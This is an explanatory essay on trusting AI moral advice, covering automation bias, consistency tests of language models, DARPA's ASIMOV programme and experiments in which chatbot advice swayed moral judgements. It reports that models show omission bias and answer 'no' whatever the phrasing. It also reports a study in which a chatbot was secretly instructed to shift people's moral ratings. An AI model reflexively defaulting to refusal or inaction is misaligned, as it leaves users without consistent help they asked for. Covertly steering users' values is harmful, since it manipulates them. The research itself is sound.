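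Given her point about controversy, even Sliwa, a leading defender of moral deference, wouldn't defend it on a contested question. Enoch's argument has a similar problem. Deferring to the tablet reduces the medic's risk of doing wrong only if the tablet is more likely than the medic to be right, and nobody can establish that without an agreed right answer. So the case for treating a machine as an authority on right and wrong looks weak for contested questions, even if moral deference is acceptable in general. The case for treating it as an authority on the user's own values is stronger, because the user can check its record.

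Hills doesn't claim that everyone should refuse moral testimony. She thinks people with poor moral judgement should sometimes find someone who can tell them what to do. Similarly, a temperate person stops after one glass of wine, but someone who knows they can't stop at one may do better not to start. She discusses Karen Jones's example of Peter, a man who opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it, and who should probably believe the women who point it out to him.

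### A tired doctor with one bed

The case for deferring to a machine is about as strong as it can be in the following invented example. At the end of a night shift, a doctor has one intensive-care bed and two patients who need it, a retired teacher and a bus driver. Over the past year, when she was rested, she reviewed several hundred old cases and recorded whom she would have admitted. A program trained on half of those decisions matched 92% of the rest. She also knows from testing herself that her choices at this hour match her rested choices 80% of the time. Tonight she leans toward the teacher, but the program recommends the bus driver.

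What she would decide if she were rested serves as a kind of right answer here. The program matches that rested view 92% of the time, and she matches it 80% of the time when tired. If their errors are independent, the chance that only the program matches it is 0.92 × 0.20 = 0.184, and the chance that only she does is 0.08 × 0.80 = 0.064. So when the two disagree, the program matches her rested view 0.184 ÷ (0.184 + 0.064) = 74% of the time. If she wants to act on her own considered values, that is a good reason to switch to the program's answer, because her tired judgement is less likely to reflect them.

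But the 92% is an average. Suppose tonight's case is unusual and the program matches her on only 70% of such cases. The same calculation gives 0.14 ÷ (0.14 + 0.24) = 37%, and she should stick with the teacher. She needs the program's record on cases like this one, but that record is shortest for unusual cases. A good match also doesn't show that her values are good. If she underrates the prospects of disabled patients even when rested, the program will too, and more consistently than she does.

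She will also have to explain to the teacher's family in the morning why the bus driver got the bed, and "The program usually agrees with me" is not an explanation. If the program can show her that the driver stands to gain more from intensive care, and she sees that she had overlooked this, she has been persuaded and is no longer deferring. Checking this takes a minute or two, and she may well have that much time.

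Following the program's advice may not excuse the doctor if her decision turns out to be wrong. In *Moral Testimony Goes Only So Far*, Harman (2019) proposes that a person who receives false moral testimony always has some contrary evidence, which stops the testimony from justifying the false belief. Harman calls this proposal speculative. If it is correct, the doctor couldn't escape blame by claiming that the program had given her a justified belief.

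If the case is ordinary and a person has checked the facts but has no time to ask for reasons, following the program still seems defensible, though much depends on how well they checked.

### Weak and strong automation bias

Suppose the program recommends admitting the bus driver, but his chart contains a signed refusal of ventilation, so the bed would do little for him. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, people never consult accessible evidence that contradicts the system, as when the doctor doesn't open the chart. In the strong form, they see that evidence and follow the system anyway, as when the doctor reads the refusal and still admits him. Evidence is accessible only if a person in that role could reasonably recognise the conflict, so an operator with an impossible workload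 isn't biased in this sense.

Jovchevski and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, tie the weak form to negligence. The doctor who leaves the chart closed means no harm, but checking is her job, the chart is within reach, and her patients bear the risk. The charge of negligence doesn't fit a doctor who did read the chart. The researchers say her fault is that she treated the program's judgement as more authoritative than her own only because it came from the program. She thereby loses autonomy, in their view, because she no longer acts on her own beliefs and values.

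They give more than one argument for this and admit that some are limited. A radiologist might see a lung nodule with irregular edges in a heavy smoker and be confident that it needs further tests, but discharge the patient because the software calls it benign. He is acting against his own belief, so he isn't governing himself. But a radiologist who is unsure, and who believes the software is more reliable than he is, may be acting consistently with his own beliefs when he defers. For him, they rely on a different argument, based on the ability to revise one's beliefs. One mistake by the software needn't shake his trust, but if his trust never changes after many mistakes, it has stopped responding to evidence. They don't say how many mistakes that takes. Their last argument puts much of the fault in the workplace. If staff must write a long justification every time they depart from the software,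 they may gradually stop seeing themselves as entitled to decide.

Jovchevski and colleagues also make a moral argument based on what the operator owes other people. Institutions keep a human in charge of life-and-death decisions so that someone will weigh the reasons in each case. An operator who defers because the system is usually reliable has a reason to trust it, but has not weighed the reasons in the particular patient's case. The researchers suggest that an error made through such deference is morally more troubling than the same error by a machine with full authority to decide. That is hard to accept from the patient's side, since an operator who might have caught the error offers at least some protection.

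It is uncertain how often strong automation bias occurs. Jovchevski and colleagues cite the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, in which experts made 560 estimates with AI assistance and in 67 of them adopted an AI estimate that contradicted their own. The change improved 29 estimates and worsened 38, and only the 38 count as bias. But the experts had made their unaided estimates two weeks earlier, so a changed answer doesn't prove that they set aside contrary evidence they had in mind. An experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues is a better example. Players studied a partner's record and then decided whether to cooperate. Among players who thought the partner very likely to refuse, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% cooperated when advice labelled as coming from an AI recommended it. Advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect.

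The distinction works well for facts, like a signed refusal or a missing pulse. It works less well for values. A medic who thinks continuity should count for very little, but treats the sergeant because the tablet says so, hasn't ignored any evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues define overtrust as trust beyond what a system's actual capabilities warrant, and on this question there is no accepted measure of capability. Their arguments about autonomy and justification still apply, though. The medic has acted against a value they hold and can't explain why, and this would be a fair complaint whichever casualty ought to have had the tourniquet. (As remedies, they propose software that questions the operator or displays evidence against its own recommendation.)

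### Whether reliance erodes moral skill

People who regularly defer to a machine might become worse judges over time, even if deferring is sensible in each case. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who teach at the US Army Command and General Staff School, make this argument about military officers in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*. They start from Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and choose well. People acquire it by deliberating, much as they become brave by doing brave things. An officer who keeps leaving the deliberation to software forms a habit of accepting answers instead. They conclude that AI could weaken commanders' judgement even while it makes their decisions more accurate and less biased.

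There is little evidence that deferring to machines erodes people's moral skill. Ringquist and Thompson argue from Aristotle and from army doctrine. They discuss Israel's use of AI to speed up targeting in Gaza, but say that whether the leaders lost moral skill is beyond the scope of their article. Landes and colleagues point to research in which habitual use of satellite navigation harmed people's spatial memory. They also mention, in a footnote, a study of professional Go players who improved after observing how AI programs play. The effect probably depends on how people use the software, since a driver can follow directions without learning the route, while a Go player may learn from studying a strange move. Jovchevski and colleagues describe loss of skill as well documented in aviation and medicine, but flying by hand and reading a scan are different skills from weighing one patient's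 claim against another's.

Moral skill is harder to measure than navigation, where a driver either finds the way or doesn't. The abilities Hills describes suggest a method. Researchers could test medics without the tablet, before they start using it and again a year later, by giving them new pairs of casualties to choose between. The medics would explain each choice and say which changes in the facts would reverse it. Explanations that became less detailed, or no longer changed with the facts, would be evidence of lost skill whichever casualty the medics chose. Researchers would also need a comparison group without the tablet, because people may lose skill simply from rarely facing such choices.

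How much the loss of skill would matter depends on what the adviser is for. Landes and colleagues judge advisers by whether they improve the user's moral motives and understanding, and say that by this standard consequences matter less. The teacher and the bus driver would presumably disagree. A hospital has to care about both the doctor's decision tonight and her decisions over the next twenty years. It could reasonably accept some loss of skill if the software improved enough of her decisions and was always available when she needed it.

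### The limits each side accepts

The critics don't rule out deference. Jovchevski and colleagues think it can be rational when a system reliably and significantly outperforms people on tasks that people can't check, at least in a reasonable time. Landes and colleagues allow that advice based on a user's own principles may help the user do more good overall. Ringquist and Thompson say that an officer who routinely ignores useful tools may lack prudence.

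Writing in 2017, Giubilini and Savulescu also accepted that people handled many complex situations better than any existing software, and that software can't replace the feeling of approval that, on some theories, is part of holding a moral view. More importantly, they want moral experts to build basic limits into the adviser, one of which could be that it never advises killing anyone. They accept that killing is sometimes permissible, for example in defence of others, and that their adviser wouldn't be reliable in such cases. They don't think this matters much, because such cases are very rare and users would be no worse off than without an adviser. They hope more sophisticated software might eventually handle the exceptions.

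Such cases are rare in ordinary life but not in war. With this limit in place, their adviser therefore couldn't be relied on to say whether a military gain justifies civilian deaths. The critics' exception for systems that outperform people doesn't cover this question either, since nobody can show that a system is better than people at weighing lives against a military gain. Triage is less clear, because a medic who treats the sergeant isn't killing the private. A rule against advising on killing therefore wouldn't stop the software from recommending who gets the tourniquet.

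## Testing a machine's ethical advice for consistency

Even without an agreed right answer, a medical service can check whether a triage tablet's advice stays the same when nothing relevant has changed. Researchers have run similar checks on language models, mostly with everyday dilemmas, and most of the models failed at least some.

### Five tests on one dilemma

Suppose the tablet runs a language model. An orderly is about to put the only tourniquet on the sergeant. The medic types in the details of both casualties and asks, "Should I step in and have him use it on the private?" The model's answer is "no", so the sergeant gets the tourniquet.

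The simplest test is to ask the same question several times. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the answers can differ. If the model answers "no" 18 times out of 20, about one answer in ten differs by chance, and results from the other tests are meaningful only if the answers change more often than that.

The tester can then reword the question. "Ought I to intervene so that the private gets the tourniquet instead?" means the same thing and should get the same answer.

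A similar test is to change an irrelevant detail, such as the day of the week or the order in which the medic lists the casualties, and check that the advice stays the same. This only works if people agree that the detail is irrelevant. If swapping the two men's ranks changes the advice, then the advice depends on rank, and some medics would accept that.

To swap the meanings of "yes" and "no", the tester asks, "Should I let him go ahead?" If the model's advice favours the sergeant, its answer should now be "yes". If the model answers "no" to both questions, the medic cannot follow its advice, which rules out both stepping in and standing back.

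The last test recasts an action as an omission. The orderly is now about to treat the private, and the medic asks whether to step in and send the orderly to the sergeant instead. A model that favours the sergeant should answer "yes". One that answers "no" in both situations leaves the tourniquet with whoever was already about to get it. In psychology, omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing.

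A tester needs four questions to tell omission bias from a mere habit of answering "no":

| The orderly is about to treat | The medic asks | Model that favours the sergeant | Model that favours inaction | Model that always says "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the sergeant | Should I step in? | no | no | no |
| the sergeant | Should I let him go ahead? | yes | yes | no |
| the private | Should I step in? | yes | no | no |
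| the private | Should I let him go ahead? | no | yes | no |

If the tester asks only "Should I step in?", a model that favours inaction and one that always answers "no" will give the same responses.

Failing the omission test is also weaker evidence of a fault than failing the yes–no test. Many people think causing harm is worse than allowing it, and a medic might have good reasons not to overrule an orderly who has already started. It is hard to think of a comparable reason for giving opposite advice when only the grammar of the question has changed.

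### Omission bias and yes–no bias in language models

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports four studies comparing models with people. The first used 22 dilemmas and a representative US sample of 285 people. Thirteen of the dilemmas were moral ones, such as whether to allow a medically assisted suicide, and nine set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. In the moral dilemmas, the models preferred inaction more strongly than people did, whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule.

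The second study, with 474 people, used logically equivalent versions of the dilemmas and found the yes–no bias. Most of the models tended to answer "no", so their advice flipped with the phrasing. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, made an exception for GPT-4o. The third study, with 491 people, found both biases again in dilemmas adapted from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their behaviour.

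404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, on the Reddit dilemmas, the gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 for the four models. In questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to do anything. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before. A tester who asked only the second kind of question, such as "Do you stay in the job you hate, which helps a lot of people?", would have concluded that the models were almost always altruistic.

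Cheung and colleagues describe omission bias as stronger in models than in people, which means people have it too. But Dolan reports that the human participants showed neither bias on the everyday dilemmas.

To find the cause, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version that Meta had fine-tuned as a chatbot showed both biases strongly. The raw version, trained only to predict text, did not, and neither did Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. They conclude that the biases probably come from fine-tuning for chatbot use, in which developers adjust a model toward replies that people rate highly. If so, the raters rewarded the biases without being able to see them, because someone who rates one reply at a time doesn't learn how the model would have answered the opposite question. However, the comparison covers only one family of models,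 and it identifies the stage of training responsible but not the particular ratings. The studies also didn't test whether the biased advice changes what people do.

### Whether newer models are more consistent

The closest follow-up, *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026), presents a benchmark, a standard set of test items for comparing models, with two versions of each dilemma. In one dilemma, a driver's friend knows how to put down an injured deer. The first version asks whether the driver should tell him to do it. In the second, the friend will do it unless the driver stops him, and the question is whether the driver should. A model that answers "no" both times lets the deer suffer in the first version and lets the friend kill it in the second.

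Lee and colleagues tested eight mostly small or older models, which gave two "no" answers in 6.3% to 55.0% of dilemmas. In three model families where they could compare two sizes, the larger model had the lower rate. They then tested five more models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave two "no" answers in 17.9% of dilemmas, Grok 4.3 in 11.9% and GLM-4.6 in 25.2%. GPT-4o, a 2024 model that Cheung and colleagues had also tested, had the lowest rate of all, at 6.0%. The problem therefore persists in later models, and newer models aren't necessarily more consistent.

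Some models also err towards intervening. Grok 4.3 recommended intervening in both versions of 14.7% of the dilemmas. Together with its cases of omission bias, this made its advice contradictory in more than a quarter of the dilemmas. A developer who checked only for omission bias would have missed over half of those contradictions.

These rates depend heavily on which dilemmas Lee and colleagues kept. They had a language model play five moral philosophers, including a utilitarian and a Kantian, and kept only the 218 of 657 dilemmas in which at least two of the five consistently favoured opposite outcomes. The five additional models gave two "no" answers in 16.6% of the selected dilemmas on average, but in only 7.5% of a random sample from the full set. The bias would therefore appear less often in general use than in the selected dilemmas. The 16.6% figure may still be the better guide for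 contested questions, because the bias grew as the simulated philosophers disagreed more.

The benchmark includes no human participants, so it can't show whether the newer models are still worse than people. Its questions are also worded so that "no" always means inaction, as if the tester in the tourniquet case had asked only "Should I step in?" The two "no" answers could come from omission bias, yes–no bias or both, so it's unclear whether the yes–no bias that Cheung and colleagues found persists.

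Lee and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias with different instructions. Asking the eight original models to reason step by step cut the average rate of two "no" answers from 30.0% to 14.0%, but about half of that improvement was offset by a rise in the rate of recommending intervention in both versions, from 6.2% to 14.3%. Asking a model to give a tentative answer and then argue against it raised the rate of two "no" answers to 40.4%. Lee and colleagues suspect that once a model has committed to inaction, its further reasoning tends to justify that choice.

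*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested whether changes in wording and detail alter a model's verdict. It presented 2,939 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum to four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and asked who was at fault. Small edits, such as a change in the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts. That is hardly more than noise, since the models changed their verdicts in 4% to 13% of cases when the question was simply repeated. Retelling the story from another point of view, such as the third person, flipped 24.3%. Flips were concentrated in morally ambiguous cases, especially those where the model had originally blamed nobody.

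The format of the request mattered even more. Two structured formats, which differed in details such as whether the explanation came first, produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva added a third format with no instructions, all three agreed in 35.7% of cases. Some of that drop may come from sorting free-form replies into five categories, a task on which two human annotators agreed only 66.1% of the time. A medic who words the question carefully still can't control the format, because the developer chooses it and the medic never sees it.

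Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' answers. They concluded that earlier claims about the moral views of language models could not be upheld.

Simple rewording may no longer change recent models' verdicts much. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models on ten pairs of paraphrased dilemmas, and each model gave the same verdict on both versions in nine or ten pairs. With only ten pairs, the true rate of agreement could be some 20 points lower. The same experiment changed the demographic details in ten other dilemmas. GPT-5.5's verdict varied in two of the ten when it answered at once and in one when it reasoned first. In a much larger test of this kind, with 50,400 trials on nine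 models, Xu, Zhu and Yan found that protected attributes of the people in a dilemma biased every model's choices.

*Incoherent by Design?* (2026) reports that several leading models gave inconsistent judgements across very similar scenarios, even when told to stick to one school of ethics. But the variations included slightly different moral tensions as well as changes of style, and a careful person might also answer differently when the tension changes. The result is therefore harder to interpret than a change in advice when "Should I step in?" is reworded as "Should I let him go ahead?"

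A model that passes a consistency test can also change when it is updated. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* tested 52 models on the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Judgements varied between versions of a model, and updates did not reliably bring them closer to human ones. A medical service would have to repeat its tests after every update, or medics could find that the tablet's advice about the same two casualties had changed.

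### Consistent advice with bad values

Most medics would reject a tablet that always recommended giving the tourniquet to the higher-ranking casualty, but it would pass all five tests. Its advice would stay the same when the question was repeated, reworded or asked with yes and no swapped, and whichever casualty the orderly was about to treat.

Training can also improve consistency without improving much else. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) of Google DeepMind trained a small model on 156 dilemmas drawn from classic novels. The model wrote competing arguments about each dilemma, judged which were better and learned from its own judgements. The researchers expected learning to argue well would help the model judge well.

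After training, the model changed its verdict in 6.6% of ambiguous dilemmas when the order of the options was reversed, down from 14.3%. But when it was given each side's account of a dispute in turn, it sided with whoever was telling the story about as often as before (44.0%, compared with 45.3%). It accepted users' framing of a problem slightly more often. Its accuracy at picking the right moral for a fable, one of the few moral tasks with an answer key, fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. It also used "must" and "should" more in its arguments, and the share of its advice on everyday problems that was indirect fell from 25.5% to 6.2%. An operator would probably find the trained model easier to trust, although its judgement was no better on these measures.

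A tester can learn more by varying details that do matter and noting when the advice changes. For example, the software that secretly counts continuity of care as worth 0.15 lives gives the sergeant a total of 1.15. Treating the private gives 0.50 plus his own chance of survival with the tourniquet, so the advice should switch to him once that chance passes 65%. A tester who raises the chance one percentage point at a time will find the switch and can work out the 0.15. The medics can then argue about whether continuity is worth that much, which no consistency test can settle.

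### ASIMOV and the idea of a readiness score

The US military research agency DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts for a programme called Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV). The programme aims to score how ethically difficult a proposed use of an autonomous system is, and how ready a particular system is for that use. It focuses on autonomous weapons, but builds neither weapons nor the software that runs them. The contractors, including Lockheed Martin and the University of New South Wales, are developing software that generates scenarios of increasing difficulty. A lone tank in a desert might be an easy scenario, while the same tank parked beside a clinic would presumably be harder.

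The contractors are exploring different theories of how to build the scale, with guidance from an advisory group on ethical, legal and societal questions. DARPA's programme page, *ASIMOV*, defines military operational values as the principles, standards or qualities that are considered important and guide military personnel in operations. It also makes adherence to the commander's intent a key part of the work. This helps when there is no agreed right answer, because a commander can say what was intended. But it replaces the ethical question with the narrower one of whether the weapon followed that intent. If one commander would accept ten civilian deaths to destroy a bridge and another would accept none, a weapon could follow each commander's intent perfectly and earn the same high mark both times.

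DARPA promised that the work would be public and that anyone could test and use the tools. Its announcement and programme page set out aims but include no scale, sample scenario or score. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

With autonomous weapons, the people who might misplace their trust are mainly the officers who decide whether to use them. A readiness score could inform these officers if it were reported with the difficulty level at which the system achieved it. An officer who knew that a weapon had passed only the desert scenarios would have a reason to keep it away from the clinic. It therefore makes sense for the plan to score difficulty separately, especially as van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that models are least stable on ambiguous cases.

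A single overall score would be more likely to inflate trust. Suppose testers run 1,000 scenarios, of which 940 have answers that everyone accepts and 60 are contested. The system gets all 940 right, but when the contested scenarios are reworded, its decision stays the same in only half of them. Counting each stable decision as a pass gives 970 out of 1,000, or 97%. For an officer facing a contested strike, the relevant figure is 50%, and even that measures only stability. A more accurate label might not prevent misplaced trust, since Skitka's students underrated their monitoring aid and still made errors by following it.

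## Experiments in which machine advice changed moral judgements

Consistency tests examine the software but don't show how its advice affects the people who read it. On a contested question, researchers can't count how often people follow wrong advice, but they can randomly assign people to receive one of two opposite recommendations and compare their judgements.

### Random advice in place of an answer key

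Suppose 200 medics read about the sergeant and the private. For 100 of them, picked at random, the tablet recommends treating the sergeant, and for the other 100 it recommends treating the private. In the first group 70 medics choose the sergeant, and in the second 40 do. Because the medics were split at random, the two groups should have held similar views beforehand, so the gap of 30 percentage points is an estimate of how much the advice influenced them.

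If no medic reacts against the tablet, the gap is the share of medics who follow its advice. About 40 in 100 would choose the sergeant whatever the tablet recommended, 30 would choose the private regardless, and 30 would follow either recommendation. If a few medics do the opposite of what the tablet recommends, they cancel out an equal number of followers, so the true share of followers is above 30 in 100.

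The gap measures influence and, like the switch rate, can't show whom the tablet misled. It also doesn't show that the people who followed the advice were unreasonable, since a medic with reason to think the tablet advises well should presumably give its advice some weight.

Comparing only two groups also can't show how much each recommendation changed the medics' choices. That takes a third group that gets no advice. If 68 in 100 medics in that group choose the sergeant, the advice to treat him had almost no effect and the advice to treat the private had a large one.

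Researchers can detect misplaced trust by telling some participants a fact that ought to lower their confidence in the adviser. If the advice still sways those participants as much as it sways the others, they aren't adjusting their reliance to the quality of the adviser, which is a fault regardless of which casualty should have had the tourniquet.

### An algorithm that imitates criminals

In *Zombies in the Loop?*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2022) report three online experiments from March 2021 in which machine advice changed moral judgements. They recruited 2,017 US residents and analysed the 1,593 who answered a comprehension question correctly. Each participant had to choose between a friend and a stranger. Some played a recruiter who thought the stranger was the better applicant but felt obliged to the friend. Others played a prosecutor deciding whose firm to raid, or a health official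 with one place to fill on a kidney waiting list.

An adviser then said, without giving reasons, either that favouring the friend was ethically acceptable or that it was unacceptable. Participants read that nobody would learn whether they had followed the advice. They marked their inclination on a scale from 0 (friend) to 100 (stranger), and the researchers counted anything below 50 as a decision for the friend.

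| Adviser | Chose the friend when told it was unacceptable | Chose the friend when told it was acceptable | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial human | 23% | 43% | 20 |
| Algorithm imitating impartial humans | 20% | 34% | 14 |
| Algorithm with an unknown basis | 21% | 32% | 11 |
| Algorithm imitating convicted criminals | 15% | 36% | 21 |
| Convicted criminal | 28% | 27% | −1 |

Participants ignored the criminal's advice but followed that of an algorithm that supposedly imitated criminals. For the algorithm whose basis was unknown, the 11-point gap just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.058), although the effect on the 100-point scale was clear.

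Participants discounted moral advice when a convicted criminal gave it in person, but not when an algorithm passed on the same kind of judgement. This difference suggests misplaced trust even if a conviction is no reason to distrust someone's moral advice. Krügel and colleagues accept that a criminal may know what is right and fail to do it. The difference is the best evidence of misplaced trust in the three experiments, and it doesn't depend on whether the recruiter ought to hire the friend.

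However, the comparison is weakened because the researchers ran the algorithm version first and the human version afterwards, rather than randomly assigning participants to an adviser. One sample was about 40% men and the other over 60%. Adjusting for sex, age and attitudes barely changed the result, which is reassuring but not as good as randomising.

The evidence that algorithms and impartial humans have the same influence is weaker. Advice from the impartial human moved people by 16 points on the 100-point scale, and the standard error on the difference between the human and each algorithm was about 5 points. Algorithms could therefore have had nearly 10 points less influence than the human without the experiment detecting it.

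### ChatGPT and the trolley problem

Unlike those fictitious advisers, the adviser in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) was a real chatbot. In December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the researchers asked it in several wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some of its answers were for the sacrifice and others against it, and the researchers kept three of each.

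A week later, the researchers showed each participant one of these answers alongside one of two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch dilemma, someone can divert it to a track where it will kill one person. In the bridge dilemma, someone can stop it only by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley but disapprove of pushing the stranger. In half of the conditions, the researchers credited the answer to ChatGPT, which they described as a chatbot that uses deep learning to talk like a human. In the other half, they credited it to an unnamed moral adviser.

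The effect in the bridge dilemma was large. The same researchers give the percentages in a later paper, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025). After reading ChatGPT's argument for pushing the stranger, 63% of participants judged it right, compared with 25% after reading the argument against. When the researchers credited the same texts to a moral adviser, the figures were 72% and 17%. In the switch dilemma, advice also shifted judgements in the expected direction, whether it came from ChatGPT (z = 3.76) or the moral adviser (z = 3.74). Values of z beyond about 2 are unlikely to arise by chance. Ostermaier described the shift as larger for the bridge in an interview with Jørgensen (2023), in *How does ChatGPT deal with moral dilemmas?*

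Krügel and colleagues conclude that revealing the chatbot as the source made almost no difference. This seems fair for the switch dilemma but too strong for the bridge dilemma, where the gap was 38 points with ChatGPT and 55 with the moral adviser, a difference that narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054). Knowing that the advice came from a machine may have weakened its influence somewhat, but the influence was still large.

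### Whether people notice the influence

After giving their judgement, 80% of participants said they would have judged the same way without the advice. That figure alone is weak evidence that they underestimated the advice's influence. Suppose x% of people would approve of pushing the stranger without advice. ChatGPT's argument for pushing then changes the judgements of at least (63 − x)% of its readers, and the argument against changes at least (x − 25)%. These minimums add up to 38 whatever x is, so they average 19%. Even if all participants knew exactly how the advice had affected them, about 80% could have said it made no difference.

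The same arithmetic weakens the evidence from 2021. The three algorithms produced gaps of 11 to 21 points, which implies that advice reversed the decisions of roughly 6% to 11% of people on balance. About a quarter said they would have judged differently without it, which is hardly too few. (Some may have been thinking of smaller movements along the scale.)

The stronger evidence comes from the judgements people said they would have made without the advice. The participants had been divided at random, so if they could discount the influence of the advice, these imagined judgements would match across the two groups. They didn't match in either dilemma or for either adviser. The gap between the groups was detectably smaller than in their actual judgements only for the moral adviser in the bridge dilemma. So some participants admitted that the advice had influenced them, but on the whole their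 corrections didn't undo the influence.

Participants also thought better of themselves than of others. In 80% of answers they said they had judged independently, but in only 67% did they say the same of the other participants, and 79% of participants considered themselves more ethical than the rest. A medical service would probably learn little by asking its medics whether the tablet had swayed them.

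### The participants left out of the analysis

The 2023 experiment recruited 1,851 people, but the analysis covers only 767. The other 59% were excluded because they failed to identify either who had advised them or what the advice was. The researchers had registered this exclusion rule in advance, so they didn't choose it to suit the results. The rule can still distort the results, because people answered the screening questions after reading the advice and making their judgement.

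Suppose the advice has no influence, and half of the people in each group of 100 think pushing the stranger is right. Suppose also that people remember advice better when they agree with it, so that 60% of those who agree pass the memory question, compared with 30% of those who disagree. In the group that read the argument for pushing, 30 people who approve and 15 who disapprove stay in the analysis, so approval is 67%. In the group that read the argument against pushing, 15 who approve and 30 who disapprove stay, so approval is 33%. The researchers would find a gap of 33 points even though the advice had changed nobody's mind.

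There is no evidence that memory was this uneven in the actual experiment, and many people may have failed because they forgot the adviser rather than the advice. An analysis of all 1,851 would avoid the problem, but it would include people who had barely read the text. Other experiments excluded far fewer participants (about a fifth in the 2021 experiments) and still found an effect. So the influence is probably real, but 38 points may well be an overestimate.

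An experiment in Japan adds to that doubt. For *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, Ikeda (2024) had GPT-4 write advice for and against each option, then chose texts that eight students had rated as similarly persuasive. He analysed answers from all 1,814 participants, who each answered one question after reading advice credited to ChatGPT or to an expert. For comparison, 111 people had answered the questions without advice a few weeks earlier.

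In the switch dilemma, Ikeda found the same effect as the earlier study. Without advice, 50.5% favoured diverting the trolley, and advice from either source moved opinion in the recommended direction. In the bridge dilemma, 22.5% approved of pushing when given no advice, and he detected no difference between any of the groups (p = 0.306). With roughly 110 people per group, he would very likely have detected a gap of 38 points.

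Ikeda suggests that logical advice can't change a judgement that rests on strong negative emotion, or that Japanese participants may be more resistant to this kind of persuasion. His data don't show which explanation is right. Selective memory in the 2023 analysis could also account for some of the difference. The closest replication did not reproduce the most striking result in this literature, in which the majority judgement on the bridge dilemma flipped with the advice.

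### Whether the reasons matter

In a further pre-registered experiment with 1,269 participants, published as *Justification optional*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl tested whether the arguments that came with ChatGPT's answers in 2022 were what persuaded people. They gave some participants a recommendation with an ethical justification and others the recommendation alone, and credited it either to a chatbot or to a human moral adviser. Participants accepted the recommendation just as readily without the justification, whether it was credited to the chatbot or the human.

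The result looks like deference, since people adopted a verdict that came without reasons. But in a dilemma as simple as the trolley problem, a bare recommendation to sacrifice one person may be enough to make readers think of the five who would live, and they may then persuade themselves. An experiment that compares only final judgements can't distinguish deference from self-persuasion.

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used dilemmas that people might actually bring to a chatbot. In one, a man has agreed to sell his laptop to his uncle for $200 and then finds he could get $300 online. GPT-4o wrote four sentences in favour of keeping the promise and four in favour of taking the money. The researchers told 189 people in the UK either that the advice came from ChatGPT or that it came from a man with a doctorate in philosophy.

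People who read the selfish advice made judgements about 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than people who read the altruistic advice. The source of the advice made no detectable difference, even though participants rated the philosopher as more reliable.

A second experiment, with 490 people, tested whether people would be more careful with advice from an AI that had already advised them badly. Participants first asked an "AdviceAI" their own questions. It was GPT-4o, instructed to be either useful or useless. When one person asked about teammates who don't do their share, the useless version told them to hold daily sessions of interpretive dance and buy at least three varieties of potted plant. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the useless version −33 and the useful one 38. Both groups then got the same sensible-looking advice about one of two everyday dilemmas, and the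 useless version influenced people's judgements no less than the useful one did.

Judgements moved by 18.5 points on average, though this counts movement in either direction. The researchers picked the two dilemmas because the advice had swayed judgements about them in the first experiment, so the typical effect is probably smaller.

These people may not have done anything wrong. Someone who has talked nonsense about potted plants can still make a good point about promises, and a listener who judges that point on its merits isn't deferring. The third experiment bears on this because it varied the reasons given for the advice. Good reasons were no more persuasive than no reasons, as in *Justification optional*, but obviously absurd reasons may have made the advice less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer one response at a time and accept any that seems good enough.

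This would catch a tablet that gives absurd advice, but not one with a hidden weighting, because "treat the sergeant" looks sensible. The experiment also suggests that a warning about the tablet's poor record might do little on its own, since participants had seen AdviceAI's record for themselves.

### Conversations, real stakes and older models

In the experiments described so far, the advice that mattered was a fixed text, but Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used chatbot conversations in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong read moral scenarios, such as one in which a manager promotes a relative despite her poor performance, and rated how immoral each act was on a nine-point scale. They then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their rating, and four with one that kept to non-moral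 topics.

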